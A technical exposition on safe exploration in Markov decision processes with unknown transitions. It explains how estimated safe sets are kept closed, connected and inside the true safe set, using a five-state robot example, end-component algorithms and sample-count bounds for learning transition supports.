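# Estimated safe sets in Markov decision processes with unknown transitions: keeping them connected and inside the true safe set

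## What a safe set is, and what is asked of an estimate of it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to act by trying actions and observing what follows. Safe exploration is the problem of learning this way when some mistakes are unacceptable because they would wreck a machine or injure a person. The agent has to avoid those mistakes while it still knows little about its surroundings.

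Researchers often restrict an agent to a list of permitted actions for each situation, called a safe set. The list starts with actions already known to be harmless and grows as the agent collects data. The true safe set depends on facts about the environment that the agent has yet to learn, so the agent works with an estimate. In a useful estimate, every permitted action is actually safe (containment), and the agent can travel between any two situations in the set using only permitted actions (connectivity). Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter (2021) defined both properties exactly in *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies*, for environments in which actions have random outcomes with unknown probabilities.

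### A five-state example

The standard model of such an environment is the Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions and a transition function T, where T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A state-action pair is a state together with one action available in it, and each pair has a reward. A policy picks an action for every state. Roderick and colleagues assume finitely many states and actions and use a negative reward to mark a pair as dangerous. Their agent knows the rewards from the start, so it knows which pairs cause immediate harm, but it does not know T.

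Suppose, for example, that a robot operates in a small building. Its states are the dock D, a corridor C, a ramp R, a basement B, and a state X that stands for damage, in which every action is dangerous. The robot has nine state-action pairs outside X.

| Pair | Next state | Initial safe set | True safe set |
|---|---|---|---|
| D stay | D | yes | yes |
| D go | C | yes | yes |
| C back | D | yes | yes |
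| C up | R (0.8), C (0.2) | no | yes |
| C down | B | no | no |
| R back | C (0.9), R (0.1) | no | yes |
| R rush | C (0.95), X (0.05) | no | no |
| B stay | B | no | no |
| B climb | C (0.9), X (0.1) | no | no |

The support of a state-action pair is the set of next states with a probability above zero. C up has the support {R, C}. R rush has the support {C, X}, although X follows only once in twenty attempts on average. Under a strict standard of safety, the size of that probability does not matter. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026) point out in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* that an agent can be sure of never violating a constraint only if every possible next state is safe, however improbable.

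### Immediate and delayed danger

None of the nine pairs causes damage at the moment the robot takes it. Damage happens only in X, where every action is harmful, but R rush and B climb are dangerous because they can lead to X. Roderick and colleagues call this delayed danger, as opposed to immediate danger. Their example is a tightrope walker who has just lost balance and will fall, but has not yet come to harm.

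The distinction goes back at least to *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2008) by Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues, who were working on the control of industrial plants. They called a transition fatal if its reward fell below a threshold, and a state supercritical if no policy starting there could guarantee avoiding fatal transitions forever. They tested their method on a simplified gas turbine, where more fuel gives more power but, at fuel settings above 0.5, also amplifies humming in the combustion chamber, which can damage the turbine when heavy. The controller can change the fuel setting by only 0.05 per step.

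Under their equations, a state with a high reward can still lead unavoidably to a fatal transition. With fuel at 0.9 and humming at 1, the reward is about 3.2, far above the fatal threshold of −1. Even if the controller immediately starts cutting the fuel at every step, the humming grows by factors of 1.7, 1.6, 1.5 and so on. By the sixth step it is about 8.9 and the reward has dropped to −1.65, which is fatal. Every other sequence of actions also leads to a fatal transition.

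*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) gives a more familiar example, a car that has hit nobody but is too fast and too close to a pedestrian to stop. The paper calls such a state irrecoverable and assumes that the violation follows within a fixed number of steps, so an agent with a good enough model can foresee it by planning that far ahead. *Learning Barrier Certificates* (2021) uses the same word and describes irrecoverable states as a major challenge for the field. In *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (2021), the counterpart is a patient who will have a bad outcome with probability 1 whatever the treatment.

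The basement, B, poses a different problem. A robot can stay there forever without being damaged, so B is neither supercritical nor irrecoverable. But the robot can leave only by climbing, and one climb in ten ends in X. To address similar cases, *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) makes the ability to return the core of its definition of safety. One of its examples is a skier who avoids a slope because the valley below has no lift.

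### From closed sets to the true safe set

A definition of safety for the robot has to rule out both X and the basement. Closure rules out X. A set Z of state-action pairs is closed if, for every pair in Z, every state in the pair's support has an action in Z. An agent that starts in a closed set Z and takes only actions from it never leaves it, because each action leads to a state that also has an action in Z. Roderick and colleagues call a closed set safe if none of its pairs has a negative reward.

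Control theorists have long used a similar notion, the controlled invariant set. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) describes it as a set in which, from any state, some control action keeps the system inside indefinitely. A set of state-action pairs also specifies which actions do so. At R, for example, the robot may go back but may not rush, and a list of states would not show that.

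A closed set can still trap the robot in the basement. The single pair B stay is closed and safe, and so is the set of seven pairs that leaves out only R rush and B climb. A robot confined to those seven pairs would never come to harm, but it could not leave the basement once it had gone down. Yang and colleagues nevertheless aim for the largest closed safe set, which they call the maximum feasible zone. A robot that is never restarted could be stranded permanently in such a set, but their choice makes sense because they assume that a run can begin in any state, so a stranded robot loses only the rest of one run.

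A stronger notion is therefore needed. A set is communicating if it is closed and if, for any state s′ in it, some policy that never leaves the set reaches s′ with probability 1 from every other state in the set. Roderick and colleagues prove that, for a closed set, the second condition is equivalent to one that looks much weaker: for any two states, some policy inside the set gets from one to the other with positive probability in finitely many steps. This holds because closure keeps the robot in the set after a failed attempt, so it can try again. When C up fails, for example, the robot is still in C, and the probability of n failures in a row is 0.2ⁿ, which shrinks to zero as n grows.

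The initial safe set, Z0, is a communicating set of safe pairs that the agent receives before its first step. Here it contains D stay, D go and C back. A pair is returnable if some policy leads from it back to Z0 with probability 1 and never takes a dangerous action on the way. The true safe set consists of all pairs that are returnable under the real transition probabilities. It is always closed, because the same return policy still leads safely back to Z0 from any state that can follow a returnable pair.

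In the example two pairs join the initial three. From R the robot can choose back until it works, so R back is returnable. C up is returnable too, since it leads either to R or to C, and the robot can get home from both. The other four pairs fail:

- R rush leads to X with probability 0.05, and no policy can undo that.
- B climb has the same defect, with probability 0.1.
- B stay never does harm, but it never leads anywhere either.
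- C down leads to B for certain, where the robot can only stay for good or risk the climb.

C up and C down are the choices the robot faces at the limit of what it knows. Roderick and colleagues call such pairs edges of Z0, because the state belongs to the set but the action does not. Neither causes immediate damage, so whether each belongs to the true safe set depends entirely on what the robot could do afterwards.

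Returnability guarantees that the agent can get from a pair back to Z0, but not that it can get from Z0 to the pair. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, therefore require any state that an agent may visit to be safe in itself, reachable and returnable. Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Stochastic Explorer*, extend these conditions to random movements as immediate safety, safe arrival and safe return. Roderick and colleagues deal with arrival by assuming that the true safe set is communicating. The assumption is mild because a state that the agent can never safely reach does not affect a run that starts in Z0.

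### Containment and connectivity

The estimated safe set consists of the pairs that the agent can currently certify as safe from its data. In Roderick and colleagues' algorithm, this set starts as Z0 and never shrinks. They prove that it is always a communicating subset of the true safe set, as long as all the agent's confidence bounds (the margins of error around its estimates of T) hold.

Without containment, the robot risks damage. Twenty earlier rushes could all have ended in the corridor, which happens with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If the robot concludes from this record that C is the only possible next state, it may add R rush to an estimate that already includes C up and R back. The enlarged set will then look closed and communicating by every check the robot can run. But the true support of R rush still includes X, and damage is more likely than not within fourteen more rushes.

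Without connectivity, the robot can get stuck even if containment holds. An estimate made up of Z0 and C up, without R back, contains four pairs, all in the true safe set. But a robot that goes up will eventually reach the ramp, where it has no certified action and must either halt for good or gamble between back and rush. The seven-pair set strands the robot in the basement instead. It also violates containment, because C down and B stay are not returnable and so lie outside the true safe set. An agent can get stuck even in a region that has a safe way out, if it has not yet been able to certify that way.

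Ordinary exploration algorithms give no protection here, because their guarantees usually assume that the agent can always recover. According to *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020), it is well known that agents with strong performance guarantees in trap-free environments fall into traps where traps exist. A trap is a group of states that the agent cannot leave.

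An agent that gets stuck also learns less. Moldovan and Abbeel simulated a rover on two square kilometres of Martian terrain for 15,000 steps and measured how much each explorer reduced the entropy (uncertainty) of its map. A conventional explorer promptly got stuck in a crater and reduced it by 3,214. An explorer that kept a 98% chance of being able to return reduced it by 7,680. Lowering the required chance to 70% raised the reduction to 35,975. At 100%, safe exploration was impossible, presumably because the rover's beliefs about the height of the ground always left some chance of a bad slope. A definition that requires returning with probability 1, as the true safe set does, is therefore usable only where the agent can rule out next states altogether.

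Moldovan and Abbeel also object to defining safety through sets of pairs, because once some risk is acceptable, whether a pair is safe depends on how often the policy uses it. With a limit of 10% on the chance of damage over a whole run, two rushes are acceptable (9.75%) but three are too many (14.3%), so it makes no sense to label R rush as safe or unsafe. The objection is sound, but it does not apply when the tolerance is zero, because a pair that cannot lead to harm is harmless however often it is used. The strict definition therefore suits Roderick and colleagues, who want a guarantee over arbitrarily long runs. Their theorem still leaves a small probability of failure because the confidence bounds may be wrong, but that probability does not grow with the number of steps.

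### Why the agent needs a safe set to begin with

The robot cannot find its first safe actions by itself. Suppose it is on the dock and knows that X is bad, but has no information about T, so it cannot tell whether staying or going leads to X. In one possible building, going is harmless and staying ends in X; in another, the reverse is true. Before its first step, the robot has no data that could distinguish the two buildings. Any rule it follows, even a random one, therefore picks the damaging action with probability at least one half in at least one of them.

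Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call a problem like this "Heaven or Hell". They group existing approaches by whether they assume that every error is recoverable, give the agent prior knowledge, or let it ask for outside help. Their own agent consults a mentor. The initial safe set is a form of prior knowledge, and there is little disagreement that an agent without a mentor needs some. Turchetta and colleagues call safe exploration hopeless unless the agent starts in a safe location. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, observe that an agent with no prior certificate of safety would take its first action without any constraint.

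Z0 is in effect information about transitions. If the robot knows that Z0 is closed, it knows that D go cannot lead to the ramp, the basement or X. The algorithm of Roderick and colleagues accordingly discards every candidate for T under which the agent could leave Z0 by taking a pair in Z0. If the information is wrong, nothing proved from it holds. In industry, Z0 may come from the controller that already runs the plant. Hans and colleagues propose using that controller as a fallback whenever it is known to act safely.

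The initial set can be very small. Turchetta and colleagues note that a single state with an action leading back to itself meets their requirements, so D stay alone would be enough. However, a robot that started with only D stay could only stand still. With all three pairs of Z0, it can move about and collect data without getting stuck, but only about those three pairs. To certify C up before trying it, the robot also needs prior knowledge about which pairs behave alike.

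## When every safe state can be reached from every other

If the robot knew the transition function T, it could compute its safe set instead of estimating it. It would first discard every state-action pair that might lead to damage, then every pair that might cut it off from home. Learning algorithms such as that of Roderick and colleagues do the same with the transitions they have learned.

### Pruning to the largest closed set

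The robot starts with all pairs whose reward is not negative. It removes any pair that can lead to a state with no remaining actions. Each removal may leave another state without actions, so the robot repeats the check until a full pass removes nothing.

In the building, the procedure starts with nine pairs, none of them in X. The first pass removes R *rush* and B *climb* because both can lead to X. The ramp (R) still has *back* and the basement (B) still has *stay*, so the second pass removes nothing and seven pairs are left. Some buildings need more passes. If the basement were flooded and staying there also caused damage, the first pass would leave B with no action, so the second would remove C *down*.

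The procedure never removes a pair that belongs to a closed safe set. While all the pairs in such a set remain, every state that can follow one of them still has an action, so none of them can be the first to be removed. The result therefore contains every closed safe set. It is also closed, so it is the largest closed safe set, which Yang and colleagues call the maximum feasible zone.

*An O(n²) Time Algorithm for Alternating Büchi Games* (Chatterjee and Henzinger, 2011) describes the same computation as pruning, for a game in which two players move a token around a graph. A player's attractor is the set of positions from which that player can force the token to a given target. The positions outside it form a closed set, where the opponent can keep the token forever. Finding the attractor takes time linear in the size of the graph, so pruning is fast. For the robot, the target is X, and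 chance plays the role of the player forcing the token there. The strict standard of safety justifies treating chance as an adversary.

The result is the seven-pair set that strands the robot in the basement, so it is closed but not communicating.

### Maximal end components

Researchers in formal verification, who prove properties of hardware and software, have studied communicating sets for decades, calling them end components. In *INTERLEAVE*, Bansal and Singh (2025) define an end component as a set of state-action pairs that is self-contained (closed) and strongly connected, meaning its transitions give a path from every state to every other. An end component is maximal if no larger one contains it.

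Maximal end components never overlap. If two communicating sets share a state, the agent can travel between them through that state, so their union is communicating too. There are therefore at most as many maximal end components as states, as *Optimising expectation with guarantees for window mean payoff in Markov decision processes* (2025) notes.

The standard algorithm uses strongly connected components, which are the largest groups of states with a path from each member to every other. It finds these groups, deletes every pair that can lead out of its group, and repeats. A group that no pair can leave is a maximal end component. Starting from the robot's nine pairs, the algorithm takes three rounds:

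1. D, C, R and B form one group, because the robot can go down to the basement and may succeed in climbing back. R rush and B climb can lead out of the group to X, so the algorithm deletes them.
2. The basement now has no way out, and the group splits into {D, C, R} and {B}. B stay never leaves its group, so it is a maximal end component by itself. C down leads from one group to the other, so the algorithm deletes it.
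3. D, C and R are still connected and no pair leads out. Their five pairs (D stay, D go, C back, C up and R back) form the other maximal end component.

The first round shows why strong connection is not enough, since it puts the basement and the dock in the same group even though every climb carries a 10% risk of damage. Hartmanns, Kohlen and Lammich (2025) explain in *Efficient Formally Verified Maximal End Component Decomposition for MDPs* that an agent in a strongly connected component can stay inside on the next step with positive probability, while in a maximal end component it can do so with probability 1.

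The pair C down belongs to neither end component, since the robot can take it only once. Under any policy, an agent ends up in some maximal end component with probability 1. A robot that chose at random among the seven pairs would therefore move between dock, corridor and ramp until it eventually went down, and it would never come back.

The component that contains Z0 lies inside the true safe set, because the robot can return to Z0 from any pair in it with probability 1 by safe actions. If the true safe set is communicating, as Roderick and colleagues assume, it cannot extend beyond this component, which is the largest communicating set around Z0, so the two sets are identical. Without that assumption, the true safe set can also contain returnable pairs that the robot could never reach, such as going through a one-way door from a loading bay to the dock.

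### What the computation costs

Each round of the standard algorithm finds at least one end component, because every finite graph has a strongly connected component with no edges leaving it. There are therefore at most as many rounds as states, and each round takes time linear in the size of the graph, so the total time is of order n·m for a graph with n vertices and m edges. Chatterjee and Henzinger reduced this to order n², the best bound at the time for graphs with many edges. *Near-Linear Time Algorithms for Streett Objectives in Graphs and MDPs* (Chatterjee, Dvořák and colleagues, 2019) reduced the expected time to order m, up to logarithmic factors. Its algorithm uses randomness only to track strongly connected components as edges are removed. *Almost-Linear Time Algorithms for Decremental Graphs* (2024) gives a deterministic way to do this that is only slightly slower, which should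 make the whole computation deterministic.

These bounds are a poor guide to speed in practice. Bansal and Singh cite an evaluation of symbolic algorithms, which handle whole sets of states at once in compressed form. In that evaluation, the basic method ran faster than newer ones with better bounds. Bansal and Singh's own algorithm has the same worst-case bound as the basic method, but solved 19 more of 368 benchmark problems within the time limit and was on average 3.81 times as fast on the 149 that both solved.

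The algorithm saves work by deleting pairs that cannot belong to any end component early. Suppose it looks at the seven pairs, starting from the basement, B, and finds that B leads only to B. The pair C down enters B from C, but B cannot reach C, so the pair cannot belong to any end component. The algorithm deletes it at once, before working out all the other groups.

Correctness matters more than speed when a robot's safety depends on the result, because a programming error could add a pair like R rush to the set. Hartmanns and colleagues gave the first machine-checked proof that an algorithm of this kind is correct. They extended the proof to efficient low-level code and added that code to an existing verification tool, where it ran about as fast as the unverified version.

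The approach also works under some uncertainty about T. *Quantitative Analysis of ω-Regular Robust MDPs* (2026) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for finding maximal end components in Markov chains with uncertain transition probabilities. The algorithm alternates a closure loop with a search for strongly connected components.

### From a positive probability to certainty

The algorithm looks only for paths. Roderick and colleagues show that this is enough using a lemma: if a policy stays in a finite closed set Z and has a positive probability of reaching a given target state from every state in Z, then it reaches that target with probability 1 from every state in Z.

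For the proof, note that from each starting state there is some number of steps within which the policy has a positive probability of success. Since Z is finite, one can take the largest of these numbers, H, and the smallest of these probabilities, p, which is still above zero. From any state in Z, the policy then reaches the target within H steps with probability at least p. If it fails, the agent is still somewhere in Z, because Z is closed, and the next H steps give it another chance of at least p. Hence

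P(target not reached within kH steps) ≤ (1 − p)ᵏ,

and the right-hand side goes to zero as k grows. Roderick and colleagues use a shorter variant. They let q be the highest probability, over all starting states in Z, of never reaching the target. The same reasoning gives q ≤ (1 − p)q, which is possible only if q = 0.

Suppose the robot starts on the ramp and tries to reach the dock by choosing back at every state. R back works with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves the robot on the ramp, and C back always works. From either state the robot arrives within two steps with probability at least 0.9, so H = 2 and p = 0.9. By the lemma, the probability that the robot has not arrived after six steps is at most 0.1³, or one in a thousand. The exact probability is one in 100,000, because the robot takes longer than six steps only if R back fails five times in a row.

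The lemma requires a single policy that can reach a given target from every state, and such a policy can be constructed from paths alone. In each state, the policy chooses an action that can lead one step closer to the target, where distance is the number of steps on the shortest path. From every state, the policy then has a positive probability of following a shortest path to the target. A strongly connected, self-contained set is therefore the same as a communicating set.

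None of this depends on the exact transition probabilities. Chatterjee, Dvořák and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithms and Conditional Lower Bounds for Planning Problems*, point out that only the support of each transition matters when the goal is to reach a target with probability 1. This makes learning easier, because the agent has to find out only which next states are possible.

But the outcomes do have to be random. The same paper gives an example with three vertices, in which the first leads to the second and the second leads either back to the first or on to the target. If chance decides at the second vertex, the token reaches the target with probability 1, but an adversary could send it back every time. To satisfy the closure condition of a communicating set, the agent must allow for the worst outcome at every step, but to travel between the set's states, it can count on every possible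 outcome happening eventually.

### Why the set must be closed and finite

Without closure, the proof fails because the agent may not get another chance. Suppose a robot in the basement tries to get home by climbing. It reaches the dock with probability 0.9 from B and 1 from the corridor, so its chance is positive from both states. But it is not certain to arrive from B, because a failed climb ends in X, where it cannot try again. If it repeatedly went down and climbed back, its probability of surviving ten round trips would be only about 35%.

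The proof also requires a finite number of states. In an endless corridor where each step takes the robot towards the dock with probability 1/4 and away from it with probability 3/4, the probability of ever reaching the dock from n steps away is (1/3)ⁿ. This is positive for every n but has no positive lower bound, so there is no p for the proof to use.

### How long the journey takes

Arriving with probability 1 can still take a very long time. In a set with n states, a shortest path has at most n − 1 steps. If every possible transition has a probability of at least τ, the proof of the lemma guarantees only that p ≥ τⁿ⁻¹, so the average journey takes at most (n − 1)/τⁿ⁻¹ steps. With ten states and τ = 0.1, this bound is nine billion steps.

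Travel time matters more to a safe explorer than to an ordinary one, which learns about an action by trying it. Roderick and colleagues' agent must often learn about a doubtful action by trying a similar one elsewhere in its safe set, then travel back to use what it has learned. They therefore assume there is a number H_com, polynomial in the number of states and actions, such that in any communicating set, for any target state in it, some policy that stays within the set reaches the target from every state in the set within H_com steps with probability at least 1/2. By the argument above, the probability that the agent is still travelling after k·H_com steps is then at most 2⁻ᵏ, and the average journey takes at most 2·H_com steps. In the robot's building, H_com = 2 is enough for every safe communicating set, since even the trip from dock to ramp succeeds within two steps with probability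 0.8.

Roderick and colleagues argue that the assumption fails only in contrived examples, where the agent is at least as likely to move backwards as forwards. Their example is a line of states on which every action leads to each neighbour with probability 1/2. They state that reaching a point n steps away takes an exponential number of steps, but the correct number is about n².

An unbiased walk on states numbered 0 to n satisfies the assumption. Let the agent always move from 0 to 1, and let eᵢ be the average number of steps it needs to get from state i to state i + 1, so e₀ = 1. From any later state, the agent takes one step, and half the time this step goes backwards, after which it needs on average eᵢ₋₁ steps to return to i and eᵢ more to advance. So eᵢ = 1 + ½(eᵢ₋₁ + eᵢ), which simplifies to eᵢ = eᵢ₋₁ + 2 and gives eᵢ = 2i + 1. The average number of steps from 0 to n is the sum of e₀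 through eₙ₋₁, which is n². The agent therefore reaches n within 2n² steps with probability at least 1/2.

A walk that is biased backwards does violate it. If the agent moves forwards with probability 1/4 and backwards with probability 3/4, the same calculation gives eᵢ = 3eᵢ₋₁ + 4, so each further state takes about three times as long as the one before. A quick arrival is also unlikely. Each time the agent leaves state 0, its probability of reaching n before returning to 0 is only 2/(3ⁿ − 1), so it needs roughly 3ⁿ/2 steps or more to have even a 50% chance of arriving.

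However, travel can also take exponentially long when forward moves are more likely than setbacks. Suppose a robot is stacking n blocks, and each placement succeeds with probability 3/4 but otherwise brings down the whole tower. The robot needs n successes in a row, which takes 4((4/3)ⁿ − 1) placements on average. Tasks that must start over after a failure are realistic, so in this respect the assumption is more restrictive than Roderick and colleagues suggest.

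| Average steps to advance n places | n = 10 | n = 20 | n = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forwards 3/4, one place back 1/4 | 18.5 | 38.5 | 98.5 |
| Forwards 1/2, one place back 1/2 | 100 | 400 | 2,500 |
| Forwards 3/4, back to the start 1/4 | 67 | 1,257 | 7.1 million |
| Forwards 1/4, one place back 3/4 | 88,552 | 5.2 billion | about 10²⁴ |

The assumption is also demanding because it covers every communicating set, not just the true safe set. Suppose a building has both a lift and a slippery staircase on which the robot usually slides back. The robot can travel quickly once it has certified the lift, but until then its estimated safe set may contain only the staircase, and the assumption requires fast travel there as well. This problem doesn't arise when movement is deterministic, as in the work of Turchetta and colleagues, because n − 1 steps are then always enough.

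Slow travel weakens the guarantee on learning speed, but it does not make the robot less safe or disconnect the set. Roderick and colleagues bound the number of steps on which their agent does noticeably worse than the best safe policy, and that bound grows with H_com. If H_com is exponential in the number of states, the agent may take impractically long to learn.

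## How many observations reveal where an action can lead

Only the supports matter for finding the safe set, so a robot that does not know T needs, for each action, a complete list of the states it can lead to. The robot has to compile these lists from a finite number of observations.

### One missing state

An estimated support lists only the states that the robot has seen an action lead to. It therefore never contains a state by mistake, but it may leave out some that the action can lead to.

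This affects connectivity and containment differently. The robot can show that one state is reachable from another by observing each transition on a path between them at least once. To show that a set is closed, it must rule out any next states it has not observed. A closed, strongly connected set is communicating, so only the closure part of the robot's certificate can turn out to be false.

If the robot misses one possible next state of a pair, the estimated safe set can wrongly include other pairs as well as that one. Suppose the robot knows every support except that of B climb, and 20 attempts on a harmless copy of the climb all succeed, which happens with a probability of about 12%. The robot then lists C as the only next state of B climb, and the end-component algorithm puts the basement in the same component as the dock. The estimated safe set then wrongly includes B climb, C down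 and B stay.

### The width of a confidence interval

Roderick and colleagues estimate each transition probability by its observed frequency. They measure the total error for a pair by the L1 distance, which is the sum, over all next states, of the absolute difference between the estimated and the true probability. After n samples of a pair, this distance is, with probability at least 1 − δ_T, no greater than

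√( 2[ln(2^|S| − 2) − ln δ_T] / n ).

This expression is the width of the interval, where |S| is the number of states and δ_T is the probability that this one interval fails to hold. The paper's appendix mistakenly describes δ_T as the probability that the interval holds.

The formula follows from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error. The L1 distance is twice the largest amount by which the estimates overstate the probability of any group of states. For one fixed group, the overstatement reaches ε/2 with probability at most e^(−nε²/2). There are 2^|S| groups, but the estimates can't overstate the probability of the empty group, which is always 0, or of the group of all states, which is always 1. That leaves 2^|S| − 2 groups, so the probability that the overstatement reaches ε/2 for at least one of them is at most (2^|S| − 2)·e^(−nε²/2). Setting this equal to δ_T and solving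 for ε gives the width.

The agent recomputes its intervals as it learns and relies on all of them, so they must all hold at once. It recomputes them for at most m samples of each state-action pair, so there are at most |S||A|m intervals, where |A| is the number of actions. By the union bound, the probability that at least one fails is at most the sum of their failure probabilities. Roderick and colleagues choose δ_T = δ/(2|S||A|m), so that all the intervals hold at once with probability at least 1 − δ/2. Bounds that all hold at once are called admissible. The other half of δ covers the possibility that learning takes longer than their theorem allows.

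### From a narrow interval to the exact support

Narrowing the interval never rules out a very small probability. Roderick and colleagues therefore assume that the agent knows a minimum transition probability τ > 0, meaning that every transition has probability either zero or at least τ. They prove that if the bounds are admissible and the width for a state-action pair is below τ/2, the estimated probability of a next state is positive exactly when the true probability is.

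For a pair that the agent has tried itself, the proof has two cases. If the true probability of a state is zero, the agent never lands there, so the estimate is also zero. If the true probability is positive, it is at least τ. The estimate differs from the true probability by less than τ/2, so the estimate is greater than τ/2 and therefore positive.

The threshold is stricter than this proof needs, because it also has to work for estimates the agent transfers from similar pairs. For a pair's own data, a width below 2τ is enough. If the estimate gives zero probability to a state whose true probability is at least τ, it must overstate the probabilities of other states by at least τ in total, which makes the L1 distance at least 2τ.

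In the robot's building, |S| is 5 and the smallest transition probability is 0.05, the chance that R rush ends in X. With τ = 0.05 and δ_T = 0.001, the condition is

n > 2(ln 30 + ln 1000) / 0.025² ≈ 32,989,

or about 33,000 samples per pair.

A δ_T of 0.001 is far too large for the union bound. With nine pairs and 33,000 intervals for each, the failure probabilities add up to about 297, so the bound guarantees nothing. For all the intervals to hold together with probability 95%, δ_T has to be about 9 × 10⁻⁸. This raises the number of samples to about 63,000 per pair, which is less than double because δ_T enters the formula only through its logarithm.

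### Counting next states

The robot can find the support with much less data if it ignores frequencies and only records which states have occurred. If a next state has probability at least τ, the chance that n samples all miss it is at most (1 − τ)ⁿ. With five states in the building and τ = 0.05, the probability that the list of next states for a state-action pair is incomplete is at most 5 × 0.95ⁿ. This falls below 0.001 at n = 167, about one two-hundredth of the 33,000 samples that the L1 rule requires.

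The L1 rule takes so many more samples because it also estimates how often each next state occurs, to within 0.025. The number of samples needed to estimate a probability grows with the inverse square of the allowed error, which here means with 1/τ², whereas an event of probability τ usually occurs at least once within a few multiples of 1/τ trials. The following table gives the samples needed per pair, with five states and a failure probability of 0.001. The third row is for a robot that applies Hoeffding's inequality to each next state separately.

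| Method | τ = 0.05 | τ = 0.01 | τ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 width below τ/2 | 32,989 | 824,717 | 82.5 million |
| L1 width below 2τ | 2,062 | 51,545 | 5.2 million |
| Hoeffding interval per next state | 1,704 | 42,586 | 4.3 million |
| Counting | 167 | 848 | 8,513 |

The gap also widens with the number of states, because the L1 rule depends on ln(2^|S| − 2), which grows in proportion to |S|, while counting depends only on ln |S|. With 1,000 states and τ = 0.05, the L1 rule takes about 2.2 million samples and counting takes 270.

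Counting also helps when the robot keeps checking its data. A state stays on the list once the robot has seen it, so a list that is complete after 167 samples stays complete. The robot therefore needs to allow for only one possible failure per pair, instead of one for each sample of each pair. For all nine lists to be complete with probability 95%, 133 samples of each pair are enough, compared with 63,000 under the L1 rule.

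Roderick and colleagues need to estimate frequencies because their agent must also find a nearly optimal policy, which depends on how likely each outcome is. Keeping the estimated safe set inside the true one does not depend on those frequencies, so the 33,000 samples are a poor guide to how many observations safety alone requires.

### Certifying end components from simulations

Counting is an established technique in statistical model checking, a field in which researchers verify probabilistic systems by simulating them. Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019), in *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games*, used it to recognise end components. Their algorithm has to decide whether a simulation that keeps circling among the same states could still get out. If some pair in the group can lead out, it does so with probability at least τ, so n samples of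 that pair all miss the exit with probability at most (1 − τ)ⁿ. The algorithm therefore accepts a group as an end component once it has sampled every pair that appears to stay inside at least

n ≥ ln δ_T / ln(1 − τ)

times, where δ_T is now the error allowed for a single transition. With τ = 1/3 and δ_T = 0.1, six samples are enough.

Ashok and colleagues set δ_T using the fact that a pair can have at most 1/τ next states, since their probabilities add up to 1. In the robot's building, this limit is 20. If the robot allows an error probability of 0.001 per pair, δ_T is 0.00005 and the threshold is 194 samples, however many states the building has. The end component around Z0 has five pairs, so 970 samples, 194 for each pair, certify it with an error probability of at most 0.005. The robot does not need to know where C down leads, because an end component only requires that some actions stay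 inside.

The previously known algorithm for this setting was purely theoretical. On the benchmark problems that Ashok and colleagues tried, it would have needed between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸²⁵¹⁷ steps before its first update. Their own algorithm ran for 30 minutes on each of 16 problems and computed an interval for the probability of reaching a goal. Given only τ, it narrowed the interval to a width below 0.1 on six of them. When it was also given the number of possible next states for each state-action pair, it did so on 14 problems within six minutes.

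That extra knowledge helps so much because the algorithm no longer has to rule out unseen next states statistically. If the robot knew that R rush has exactly two possible next states, it could stop as soon as it had seen both. This takes 20 attempts on average, and the resulting list is certain to be complete.

Later work has mostly improved the estimation of frequencies. In *What Are the Odds?*, Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024) compared the statistical methods in use and reduced the number of samples by up to two orders of magnitude. They note that the L1 approach scales poorly with the number of next states. One alternative they discuss, the Clopper–Pearson interval, uses the exact distribution of the counts instead of a general inequality. For a next state not seen in n samples, the interval's one-sided upper limit is 1 − δ^(1/n), where δ is the error allowed. This limit is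 below τ exactly when (1 − τ)ⁿ is below δ, so the interval and the counting rule are equivalent for unseen states.

Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, found a more serious problem in many algorithms that keep collecting samples and recomputing intervals until the intervals are narrow enough. Most published versions give each round the full error allowance, but an interval that is valid at a sample size fixed in advance may not be valid at one chosen by looking at the data. According to Kueffner and colleagues, this invalidates the correctness proofs of six earlier works. Ashok and colleagues avoided the mistake by halving the allowance in every round, and Roderick and colleagues avoid it by giving each of the m recomputations its own share of the allowance.

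Kueffner and colleagues instead use confidence sequences, intervals that hold at all sample sizes simultaneously. Their tool needed on average 50 times fewer samples than the previous best. It assumes that the supports are known. When they are unknown, Kueffner and colleagues recommend using part of the error allowance to learn the supports first, then estimating frequencies.

A safe explorer can use this field's calculations but not its way of gathering data. Simulations can enter unsafe states and restart, but 194 rushes on the real ramp would almost certainly destroy the robot. The explorer has to sample only state-action pairs that it already knows to be safe.

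### Why the agent needs a minimum probability

All these methods rely on knowing either τ or something about the supports. They need this because two buildings could be identical except that in one of them R back has a tiny probability η of leading to X. In that hazardous building, the probability that n trials of R back never lead to X is (1 − η)ⁿ. If η is 10⁻⁸, a million trials look the same in both buildings with probability 99%. But a robot that keeps using R back forever in the hazardous building will end up in X with probability 1.

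A better test cannot solve this problem. Suppose a rule decides after at most n trials and certifies R back in the harmless building with probability at least 0.95. Any record without damage is at least (1 − η)ⁿ times as likely in the hazardous building as in the harmless one, so the rule certifies R back in the hazardous building with probability at least 0.95(1 − η)ⁿ. This is almost 0.95 when η is small. Without τ or other prior knowledge, an agent must either never certify anything new or accept a risk of error that it cannot bound.

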